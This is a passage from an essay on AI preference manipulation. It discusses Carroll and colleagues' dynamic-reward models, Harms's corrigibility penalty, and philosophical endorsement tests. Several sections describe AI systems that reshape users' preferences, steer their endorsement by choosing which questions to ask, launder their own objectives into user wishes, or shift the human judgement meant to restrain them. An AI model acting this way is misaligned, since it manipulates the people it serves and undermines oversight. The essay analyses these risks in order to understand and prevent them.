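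Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of computer code may not want to learn to write it, so simply providing it is fine, but that changes if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. Askell and Carlsmith compare the right kind of engagement to friendship. We go back to a trusted friend because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

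These rules clearly prohibit the shop chatbot's praise. A system that followed them also wouldn't time its messages for Ana's weakest hour, since a friend who did that wouldn't deserve her trust. The rule against lying is less helpful in the surgeon's case, because both sentences the surgeon could say are true. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against paternalism, so an assistant that suspects Ana of overspending can't simply decide for her.

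They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and they acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. Byrnes considers a similar approach, in which an AI learns to judge interactions as good or bad much as people do. He makes no claim about how well this works for today's chatbots, but he fears that, among the future systems he studies, an AI with strong goals of its own could gradually shift human judgement, and with it the standard meant to restrain the AI.

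## What if the preferences themselves have changed?

Most tests for manipulation compare what a person wants with what an influence leads her to do. These tests stop working if the influence has changed what she wants, as a year of notifications may have done to Ana. The methods for inferring goals from mistaken choices mostly avoid this problem by assuming that a person's goals stay the same.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve when her past, present and future ones differ. In their opening example, a woman with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. It is hard to say which instruction should count, and the assistant can also influence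 her preferences. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, so that she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Reinforcement learning normally describes a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, by adding the person's cognitive state, written *θ*. It covers anything in her that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

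T(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

which is the probability of the next world state *s* and the next cognitive state *θ*, given the current ones and the AI's action *a*. A single action can therefore change both the world and the person. Muting Ana's notifications changes what she sees on her phone tonight and, over several months, perhaps also her taste for parcels.

Each reward function assigns a value to every possible event, including events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. When Ana is a saver, she has views about evenings when she will be a keen shopper, and vice versa. An ordinary MDP could include her state of mind as a feature of the world, but it would still give each evening only one value, and whoever wrote the reward function would have to decide whose view that value reflects.

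These reward functions contain more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues define *R*_θ as the reward function that the best available learning method would infer for a person in state *θ*, so a false belief or a passing craving can look like a change in reward. They agree that hunger, for example, should probably not count, but nobody can separate such influences from preferences using behaviour alone. People's answers can also vary from day to day without any real change of mind, a problem that *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines for moral judgements. The "new" Ana in the model may therefore have new tastes, or she may just be tired.

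Changing preferences do not always create a conflict. Someone's taste in music may move from jazz to folk, but if she always wants to hear whatever she likes at the time, keeping up with her taste is the AI's best policy according to all her reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. Whatever the AI does in an ambiguous case, at least one version of the person would have preferred something else.

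They also need a way to say that an AI has influenced somebody. They assume that it could follow an inaction policy, π_noop, under which it always does nothing, and they consider how the person's cognitive state would then develop:

P(*θ*₀, *θ*₁, …, *θ*_H₋₁ | π_noop)

This probability distribution, where *H* is the number of steps, is the no-influence baseline, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. An AI influences the person's reward function if its policy produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the reward function. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes unintended side effects and does not distinguish good teaching from brainwashing, so it measures influence in general rather than manipulation.

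### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his original self at the next step. The two versions of Bob give the AI's actions these values:

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy content |
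|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the AI never to show him such content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist wants the AI to always show it, even if he loses interest. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI tries to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The totals over three steps, starting with the original Bob, are as follows.

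| AI's policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave him alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Always show him the content | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The AI will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. By the original Bob's values, those three steps are worth −300, compared with 30 if the AI had left him alone. But the original Bob can object only at the first step, and after that the AI hears from a Bob who is delighted. Over *H* steps, converting him is worth 100*H* − 200 and leaving him alone is worth 10*H*. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but from three steps onwards converting him scores higher, by a growing margin.

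Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed person can get a higher average reward than the original person ever could, an AI that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The initial loss of reward occurs once, and the higher reward afterwards outweighs it over enough steps. This matters for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, because they typically count clicks and other engagement as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Such a system can learn to change users because some become easier to please, even if it has no goal of changing anyone.

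Choosing different numbers for the example would only postpone the problem. If Bob valued the conversion at −1,000, the AI would leave him alone with shorter plans, but conversion would become the better policy once its plans reached 13 steps. To rule out conversion entirely, Bob's loss would have to grow with the length of the AI's plans. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, since the conspiracy theorist Bob could raise his own numbers in reply, and each Bob would keep raising his numbers to outweigh the other's.

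A defender of real-time reward could also accept the result and say that Bob is better off, since he gains 100 at each step instead of 10. That assumes we can compare one self's units with another's. Another example in the paper shows how odd the consequences of this assumption can be. A person originally values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, he values them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 units. Over three steps, doing nothing yields 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore overrules both selves because the influenced one rates both options 20 units higher. An app that made Ana rate every evening more generously, without making any evening better by her own standards, would also score well by this measure.

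### Keeping to the original preferences

An obvious remedy is to judge everything by a person's initial preferences. A system that did this for Bob would leave him alone. Developers do something similar when they learn a reward function from people once and then train an AI to maximise it.

This initial-reward objective can prevent legitimate changes of mind, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the AI, it will keep showing him conspiracy content, and it will draw him back in if he later loses interest by chance. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a man with unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking people again every few months does not reliably help, because someone the system has kept in one state will ask to stay there.

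In a more detailed example, a robot and a human play a cooking game in which the human enjoys adding onions to the pot or delivering the finished soup. The share of this enjoyment that comes from onions is a weight *θ* between 0 and 1. The human comes to like whichever task they do, so adding an onion moves *θ* halfway to 1 and delivering a soup moves it halfway to 0. Suppose *θ* starts at 0, so the human cares only about deliveries. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the human gives up and starts adding onions. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so a human who likes adding onions can get more enjoyment from it. After three onions, *θ* has risen to 0.875. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop the human from ever adding an onion, because even one would move *θ* to 0.5 and the human might then want to work at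 the other end of the kitchen. Neither robot lets the human try both tasks and see which is more fun.

Judging by the original preferences can also lead an AI to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but has never pursued it. His AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life, at a value of −10 per step. An assistant that serves his original preferences will push him into poetry, which changes his preferences even though the assistant has no goal of changing them. It will then keep him there, because his original preferences still favor being a poet.

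Some readers will sympathise with the assistant, since plenty of people choose a hard vocation and would resent a friend who talked them out of it. But it seems wrong that the assistant never takes into account that Derek, having tried the life, wants to stop. Real-time reward gives the more acceptable answer here, which is to leave him alone, whereas initial reward gave the more acceptable answer in Bob's case. A designer who chose between the two objectives based on only one of these examples would get the other wrong.

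### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences change. The table gives the best policy for Bob and for Derek under each objective, with both starting as their original selves.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the preferences held at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Undesirable influence |
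| Final reward | Every step, by the preferences held at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Undesirable influence |
| Initial reward | Every step, by the preferences held at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Lock-in, and sometimes influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the preferences he would have had at the baseline | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Influence, and no improvement on the baseline |
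| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that keep his preferences at the baseline | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Near-inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, by current preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Short-sighted influence |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one reward function that somebody has selected | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | Somebody must select it |
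| ParetoUD | An outcome that no version of him thinks worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Near-inaction |

Final reward has some appeal, since people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it gives an AI an even stronger reason to influence Bob than real-time reward does, because the total leaves out the original Bob's loss. Even with a single step, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. The usual way of training chatbots on human judgements resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them. Flattery or hidden gaps can make people judge an answer more favourably without making it any better. Carroll and colleagues stress that such comparisons with real training methods rest on several simplifying assumptions.

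The natural shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the standard change as the person's preferences would have changed without the AI. If Ana would have grown tired of shopping by the summer anyway, the system judges her summer evenings by those later preferences. This does not help Derek, because he would have kept dreaming of poetry without the assistant. The standard therefore stays the same, and the assistant pushes him. The constrained version prevents this by forbidding any policy that would move his preferences off the baseline. However, it would also forbid much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist, since such help is often meant to change how a person sees things.

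A myopic system, which looks only one step ahead, can still choose clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but makes people trust the site less later. Such a system may also be less short-sighted than it seems. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked each video by predicting how much the user would watch in the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers keep retraining a system like this on data generated by its own choices, and if its predictions are accurate enough, it will behave more and more like a system that plans the whole session.

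No planning length is safe in general, either. In one of their calculations, a system earns a steady 1 unit per step if it doesn't influence the user. If it does, it loses 20 units at the start and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the gains turn into losses. Influence is the better policy for any plan of 6 to 15 steps. A shorter plan ends before the gains make up for the initial loss, and a longer one includes too many of the later losses. Lengthening the plans from 5 steps to 10 would therefore introduce the influence, and lengthening them from 10 to 20 would remove it.

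Methods that look for a person's real goals behind her biases fall under the privileged-reward objective. If they find the right reward function, there is nothing wrong with maximising it, but the DR-MDP does not help us decide which one is right. Derek's case is also a warning here, because even if the reward function is well chosen, the life that maximises it can give the person a different one.

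These cases are all small and invented. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it does or how often real systems face choices like Bob's. The AI in these examples knows every reward function a person could have and exactly what would change one into another. The objectives can fail even with that knowledge, so better methods of learning preferences would not remove the problem.

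### Giving every self a veto

The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits influence, but only if every version of the person would rather have the AI's policy than have the AI do nothing. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, as judged by the person in state *θ*. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every *θ* the person could reach

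Doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule also requires the AI's policy to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy that passes would be better for some version of the person and worse for none.

The rule can allow an AI to influence someone substantially. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer teaching, but both future Taylors and the present one agree that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore argue for either career. It does not have to weigh the cook's happiness against the teacher's, which is an advantage because such comparisons went badly for Bob. But the rule doesn't determine which career to recommend, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide which career and preferences Taylor ends up with.

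The rule would probably stop an assistant from muting the notifications, since the Ana who enjoys shopping would object. It might let the assistant find her the same things for less, since both that Ana and the one who wants to save would welcome this as long as she didn't buy more as a result.

The rule's usual weakness is that it leads to inaction. Because the condition covers every state a person could reach, an action can be ruled out by the objections of a future self who may never exist. A programme to help someone stop smoking would fail the test if she could become a person who loves smoking and wants no help, even if only a tobacco company's advertising would turn her into that person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the DR-MDP, similarly argues that robustness reduces alignment to something trivial without an account of how to evaluate changes in preference.

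The rule can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This policy passes the test, although Carroll and colleagues mark it as hard to assess. Each version of Charlie compares drinking one unit with drinking two and prefers two. The anxiety does not affect the comparison, because the anxious Charlie counts it against both outcomes and the calm Charlie counts it against neither. But Charlie's experience gets worse, from −1 when he is thirsty and calm to −5 when he has enough water and is anxious about it. Unanimous approval of an outcome therefore does not show that the way of reaching it was acceptable. Ana's bank, for example, could make her save by frightening her.

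### The same numbers in a kinder story

Bob's case seems easy because most people think they know which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition with a different story that has the same mathematics. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will leave her energised, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. When tired, Diana values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will hate it.

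Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her in the same way. Yet many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to get Diana off the couch. A rule based only on the numbers can't do both, because any such rule that keeps Bob from being converted to the conspiracy theories also leaves Diana on the couch. The model can represent the choice between two selves precisely, but someone has to make that choice on other grounds.

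One could answer that the trainer should leave Diana alone as well, since she may have every right to a quiet evening. Carroll and colleagues take this worry about paternalism seriously. But the same difficulty arises for anyone who thinks at least one such nudge is justified, perhaps from a music teacher to a pupil who hates practising this week.

A better objection is that the two cases look identical only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them. The conspiracy theories are false, for example, and Diana may have signed up for the trainer herself. If we added these facts, a rule could treat the two people differently. Carroll and colleagues reply that in practice nobody could list everything relevant and elicit it from people as rewards. Adding facts also seems insufficient, since somebody would still have to decide that falsehood and consent matter and that, say, the colour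 of the couch does not. Two natural candidates for what matters are whether the person would endorse the change on reflection and how the change came about. The DR-MDP cannot represent either directly, because its reward functions evaluate actions and events in the world, not the change from one reward function to another.

Once somebody has chosen an objective, the mathematics is routine. Carroll and colleagues prove that a DR-MDP with any objective that scores whole histories becomes an ordinary MDP if the description of each state includes everything that has happened so far. Standard methods could then, at least in principle, find the best policy. Changing preferences are therefore hard for an AI more because there is no agreed objective than because of the calculation.

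### What counts as doing nothing

Several of the eight objectives depend on the no-influence baseline, so they work only if "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. It does for an assistant that stays silent until Ana asks it something, but a news feed always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice in their clickbait example because a site that ranks items by its users' votes would show it by default. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A company could make its influence look smaller by choosing a default that already keeps people scrolling.

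The AI safety researcher Max Harms has proposed using the baseline more directly. He wants an AI that leaves people able to correct it, and an AI could undermine this by changing what they want. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes his suggestion. Since he knows of no formal way to separate good counsel from manipulation, he would, as a stopgap, penalise an AI for both. His formula multiplies the AI's score for empowering a person by

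sim(P(*V* | π), P(*V* | π_noop))

Here P(*V* | π) is the probability distribution over the values the person will have if the AI follows policy π, and sim measures how similar two distributions are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they do not overlap. The AI scores lower the less her values resemble what they would have been without it. Harms has since found a serious flaw in the formula's measure of empowerment, but the comparison with the no-AI baseline raises separate questions.

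Byrnes objected that such a penalty would also discourage telling people the truth. Harms had already conceded that his penalty would discourage even harmless talk about the history of philosophy. He replied in the comments that he means it to apply to a person's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, and not to their plans for getting them. The AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. In another of Harms's examples, he was driving home from work when he learned that an accident had closed a road on his route. He took a detour, but he wanted to get home just as much as before.

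Byrnes then added a note to his post saying his original wording might be an overstatement. He still doubts that the proposal helps with the kind of AI he studies, because the difference between a person's ultimate and instrumental goals is complicated and abstract, and he has no good idea how to make an AI care about it.

Harms's reply works well for the closed shop. An assistant that tells Ana what seven parcels a week add up to probably avoids the penalty too, since it corrects her belief about how buying affects her savings. The stories about pigs are harder to classify. A listener who already cares about suffering wherever it occurs may learn from them only that pigs suffer more than she thought. Her terminal values would then be unchanged, and the stories would only have corrected a belief, as the news about the shop did. If she had never cared about animals at all, the same stories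 might give her a new value. To apply the penalty, the AI needs to know which of these people it is talking to, so it has to separate her values from her beliefs. It can't do that from her behaviour, or from the DR-MDP's cognitive state, which combines the two.

Another weakness of the baseline is that other people keep influencing Ana when her assistant does nothing. Suppose that without the assistant's help there is a 70% chance that in a year the shopping app will have made her prefer buying to saving. If the assistant mutes the notifications, the chance falls to 20%. One simple measure of similarity is the overlap between the two distributions, which here is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The penalty therefore halves the assistant's score for muting the notifications, while an assistant that left the app running would keep its full score. When the app is the system being scored, the baseline is Ana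 without notifications. Her baseline therefore depends on which system is being scored, and the assistant's baseline treats the company's influence as part of her natural development.

Harms accepts this criticism and adds a more disturbing consequence. Suppose Ana starts spending her evenings talking to the assistant and so sees fewer notifications. Her values would then drift away from the baseline. To bring them back, the assistant would have to persuade her to shop, manipulating her on behalf of a company that no longer had her attention.

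He suggests making the comparison over a much shorter time. The assistant would estimate what Ana would value if it paused for the next minute and then carried on, rather than what she would value if it had never acted. A minute's pause would hardly change what she wants, so the assistant could mute the app at her request, and the effects of a year's protection would not count against it. But the shorter comparison also makes slow influence harder to detect. If an assistant raised the chance that Ana prefers buying by a tenth of a percentage point a day, each day's similarity would be 0.999, which looks harmless. After a year, the chance would have risen by about 36 percentage points.

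A longer comparison would catch that drift, but it would also include more changes that the assistant did not cause. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, whose values shift with culture, new generations and sudden changes in circumstances. If most of Ana's friends rely on their own assistants and recommenders, those systems affect what her friends want and, through them, what she wants. Even if Ana's own assistant had done nothing all year, she would still have spent that year among people influenced by other AI systems.

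## Is a preference genuine if the person endorses it?

Measuring how far Ana's preferences have moved from a baseline ignores what she thinks of the change. She may be delighted that she has learned to enjoy new things, or she may wish she could go back. On one view, a preference is genuinely hers if she endorses it, meaning that she approves of it on reflection.

### The unwilling addict

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt presented the best-known version of this idea in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A handout on the essay from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work. If she wants the desire to concentrate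 to be the one that moves her, Frankfurt calls her wish a second-order volition. He contrasts this with a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients but has no wish to take the drug, and who therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Frankfurt then compares two addicts. Both crave a drug and also want to abstain, but both take it. One, the unwilling addict, wants his desire to abstain to win. When it loses, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College). The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire wins. An observer who saw only how often they took the drug could not tell them apart.

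Frankfurt was explaining personhood and free will, not how to infer what people value. As a test for Ana's helper, his idea becomes:

*A preference is genuinely a person's own if and only if, on reflection, she approves of being moved by it.*

This leaves open when she should reflect, how much she should know when she does, and whether she should judge only the preference or also how she came to have it.

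### Preferences about preferences

AI researchers call such higher-order attitudes meta-preferences. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposes that an AI start with a person's revealed preferences and correct them for bias, where something counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one. The AI would correct for "unendorsed factors", such as prejudice or worry, that affect the person's decisions against their wishes, and for the lack of qualities they want their decisions to have, such as consistency over time. Ana herself would then supply some of the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, but the designer would still supply the assumption that her approval settles the matter.

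Applied to the four explanations of Ana's purchases, the test gives these results:

| Explanation | Does she approve of being moved by her wish to buy? | Does she approve of how it came to move her? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | Yes, if she is candid | Yes |
| Present bias | No | No, though nobody else is responsible |
| Exploitation | No | No, once she knows about the timing |
| Preference change | Yes if she is glad of her new taste, no if she is ashamed of it | Perhaps not, even if she is glad of the taste |

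The test works best for present bias. Ana's choices over the ten evenings could reflect either a simple preference for buying or present bias. If she disowns the evening impulse and stands by her wish to save, present bias is more plausible, and the helper has a reason to offer the payday transfer. But she would also disown the impulse if she were being exploited, so the helper has to ask her about the notifications as well to tell the two apart.

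Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that any remedy for manipulation must take into account which preferences people want to have. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe service got him to like them, it would change his preferences, and he would be grateful. Other researchers have proposed judging a recommender against a no-influence baseline, or penalising any preference shift that random recommendations would not have produced. These rules would treat him the same as someone whose tastes changed against his wishes. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we cannot tell a welcome change from a manipulative one by looking at what caused it.

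They also describe preferences that people have without approving of them. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise and think less of herself for it. She may not want to lose a guilty pleasure, so a system has to learn separately what she would like to prefer in future. They suggest that a recommender show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that someone likes 1970s musicals, she can say whether that is right, and the system can treat a wrong guess as an anomaly. The recommender could also warn people before showing them something likely to change their tastes, as film ratings warn viewers about content.

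### Approval that someone else produced

Suppose the shopping company also runs a campaign telling customers that treating themselves is a form of self-respect. By September, Ana enjoys her parcels and thinks well of herself for enjoying them. The objection that this case raises has five steps:

1. A preference is genuine if the person approves of it on reflection.
2. Her approval has causes, like her other states of mind.
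3. Someone who can change what she wants may therefore also be able to change what she approves of wanting.
4. If both changes succeed, the new preference passes the test.
5. A preference that someone gave her in this way is not genuinely hers.

If step 3 is right, step 4 describes a possible case in which steps 1 and 5 contradict each other. A defender of endorsement could doubt step 3, since meta-preferences seem harder to change. Ashton and Franklin point out that a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. However, a chronic illness can change even that wish, and they concede that a recommender could aim at people's meta-preferences. It is unknown how easy this would be. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a version called preference laundering, in which a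 system slowly moves its own objectives into a user's preferences and then appears to serve the user's wishes.

The defender could instead reject step 5. Everyone gets tastes and ideals from parents, friends and advertisers, and few people think this makes all of them fake. This reply is reasonable for a taste for parcels, but much less so if someone deliberately rebuilt a person's whole outlook for profit. Philosophers who want to exclude that case usually add conditions on how a preference came about.

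A manipulator may not need to change Ana to get her endorsement. Armstrong warns in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that an AI can influence which meta-preferences people endorse by choosing what to ask them. Ana will probably say no if an assistant asks whether she wants to be someone who never treats herself, which suggests she approves of her shopping. She will probably also say no if it asks whether she wants a company to decide when she shops, which suggests she doesn't. Suppose there are 20 fair-sounding questions about her shopping, and her answers to 8 of them would express approval. An assistant that picks questions at random will hear approval 40% of the time, on average. One that can predict her answers can ask only those 8 and get unanimous endorsement without lying to her.

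Asking people about their values can also change their answers. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model talk with 30 people about their values. Twenty-one judged whether a character gathering apples in a small grid of orchards was behaving respectfully, and nine judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. After each person had commented on some examples, the model suggested which features seemed to matter to them and which others they might consider. It predicted their judgements 9 to 12% more accurately than a similar system without the reflective conversation.

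This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn what people endorse. But Blair and colleagues measured accuracy against 50 judgements that each person made after the conversation, so the design can't show whether the model learned people's values better or people adopted some of the distinctions it suggested. Adopting a distinction is harmless when the subject is apples, and people may even have been glad of the help, but a shop's chatbot could influence customers' preferences in the same way.

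### Which Ana should judge?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", a way of presenting options that steers people without removing any option. They consider a nudge acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" after the nudge. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) sets out an objection by the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself. Someone might prefer to remain child-free until the government nudges him into adopting a child, then form a strong bond with the child and be glad of the nudge. The nudge would meet the standard, but only because it changed the preferences he uses to judge it.

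The objection assumes that if an influence produces someone's approval, that approval cannot justify the influence. This is too strict as a general rule, because a good music teacher also produces the taste her pupils later use to judge their lessons. Still, later approval is weak evidence by itself, since a manipulator can obtain it too.

Earlier approval has a different weakness. Before adopting, the man has never been a parent, so his refusal may show only that he cannot imagine being one. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that for life-changing experiences the standard may not give a single answer, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. Similarly, Ana might approve of her life as a saver if the app left her alone and of her life as a shopper if it didn't, so her approval would not tell her helper which preferences to serve.

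### Higher levels and flattering pictures

People can approve or disapprove of their own meta-preferences. *Learning (meta-)preferences* illustrates this with an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. On hearing that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people would rather not choose like that, so they have a meta-preference that options they reject should not affect their choice. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, so her choice depends on the largest slice, which she rejects. She would probably want an exception to the rule, which is a preference about a meta-preference.

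Suppose a desire is Ana's own only if she approves of having it. Her approval then seems to need approval too, and so on without end. If it needs none, we have to explain why a desire about desires has an authority that other desires lack. Frankfurt replied that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises for her. This describes well how reflection usually ends, but a successful manipulator could make Ana equally decisive.

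Armstrong stops at three levels above ordinary preferences because he suspects that further levels might never stabilize. He lets higher levels overrule lower ones, but admits that a wish to stop procrastinating would be a bad guide if following it destroyed someone's imagination. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ana loves clothes and has a faint wish that she didn't, her helper should probably let her enjoy them. But somebody then has to decide how strong a meta-preference must be to override an ordinary one, and Ana's approval alone doesn't determine that.

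People may also endorse a flattering picture of themselves. If the hidden-value explanation is right and Ana believes her own talk about saving, she will disown her purchases on reflection, and a helper who trusts her will block something she values. Franklin and colleagues note that people can want to be a certain sort of person even when it makes them worse off, and that some feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones.

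The endorsement test can reject a preference that matters deeply to someone, because he may be judging it by standards that other people imposed on him. A gay man who grew up in a community that condemns homosexuality may sincerely wish that he did not desire men. The test would then treat his desire as an alien impulse, like an addict's craving, and his shame as an expression of who he really is. Many people would say instead that his desire expresses who he is and that the shame is alien to him.

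### Approval under ideal conditions

One fix is to count only the approval that a person would give under better conditions. Pettigrew reads Thaler and Sunstein as already intending this. The person would have all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and reasoning power, and no irrational habits of thought. This standard identifies many cases of manipulation. If Ana approves of her purchases only because she believes a false "almost sold out" message, or doesn't know that the company targets her at her weakest hour, she would stop approving once she learned the facts.

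The ideal conditions are themselves disputed. Pettigrew discusses someone who pays £140 a month into a pension, which a nudge would raise to £200. She cares so little about her retired self that she would rather not pay more. Whether she would approve of the nudge under ideal conditions depends on whether those conditions remove her neglect of the future, and theorists disagree about whether such neglect is irrational. Franklin and colleagues argue that requirements such as full information and calm reflection are themselves meta-preferences, which a person who trusts her feelings might not share. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, shares Infante and colleagues' objection that people have no stable ranking of options for "purified" preferences to represent.

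The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value, but he has several doubts about it. If a robot stored its goal in one part of its memory, we could give it more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. Humans have no such place to check, so idealising them helps to create the values it was supposed to find. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. A fully informed person would presumably have read it. Beforehand she might call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes, and no additional fact would settle which description is right.

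The order in which a person learned things might also affect what she ended up valuing. And a mind that knew everything relevant might be so unlike hers that she couldn't tell whether it had discovered something valuable or gone wrong. Carlsmith considers letting the person choose how to idealise herself. But if the choice depends on her present attitudes, she can't be mistaken about the procedure, and if it depends on her idealised attitudes, the definition is circular. The resulting person's approval of the procedure isn't enough, because someone who has been brainwashed may describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

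This version of the test would detect manipulation that relied on lies or secrecy, but not manipulation thorough enough to change how Ana reacts to the facts. Even if she knew everything the company had done and why, she would thank it for teaching her to enjoy life.

### Approval at more than one time

Another repair is to ask the person both before and after the change. This would rule out the nudge towards adoption, because the man would have refused it beforehand. But Pettigrew describes a second case in which the person approves at both times and the nudge still seems wrong. The numbers show how much he values each life, first in the case described earlier (the happy parent) and then in the new one (the unhappy parent):

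| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, but adopting leaves him with a life he values at only 12. If he had remained child-free, he would have had a life he valued at 120, with slight regret.

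Pettigrew therefore proposes that each self should judge by a weighted average of what present and future selves value. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, parenthood is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 to the unhappy parent, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, it is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge that first seemed illegitimate now passes. Pettigrew accepts this result because, by these weighted averages, the man would be glad of the nudge both before and after it.

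Unfortunately, a company could use the same arithmetic. Suppose Ana now values a life of saving at 12 and a life of shopping at 8, and the company can make her later self value shopping at *X*. If her later self has weight *w*, shopping wins beforehand when

(1 − *w*) · 8 + *w* · *X* > 12, which means *X* > 8 + 4/*w*

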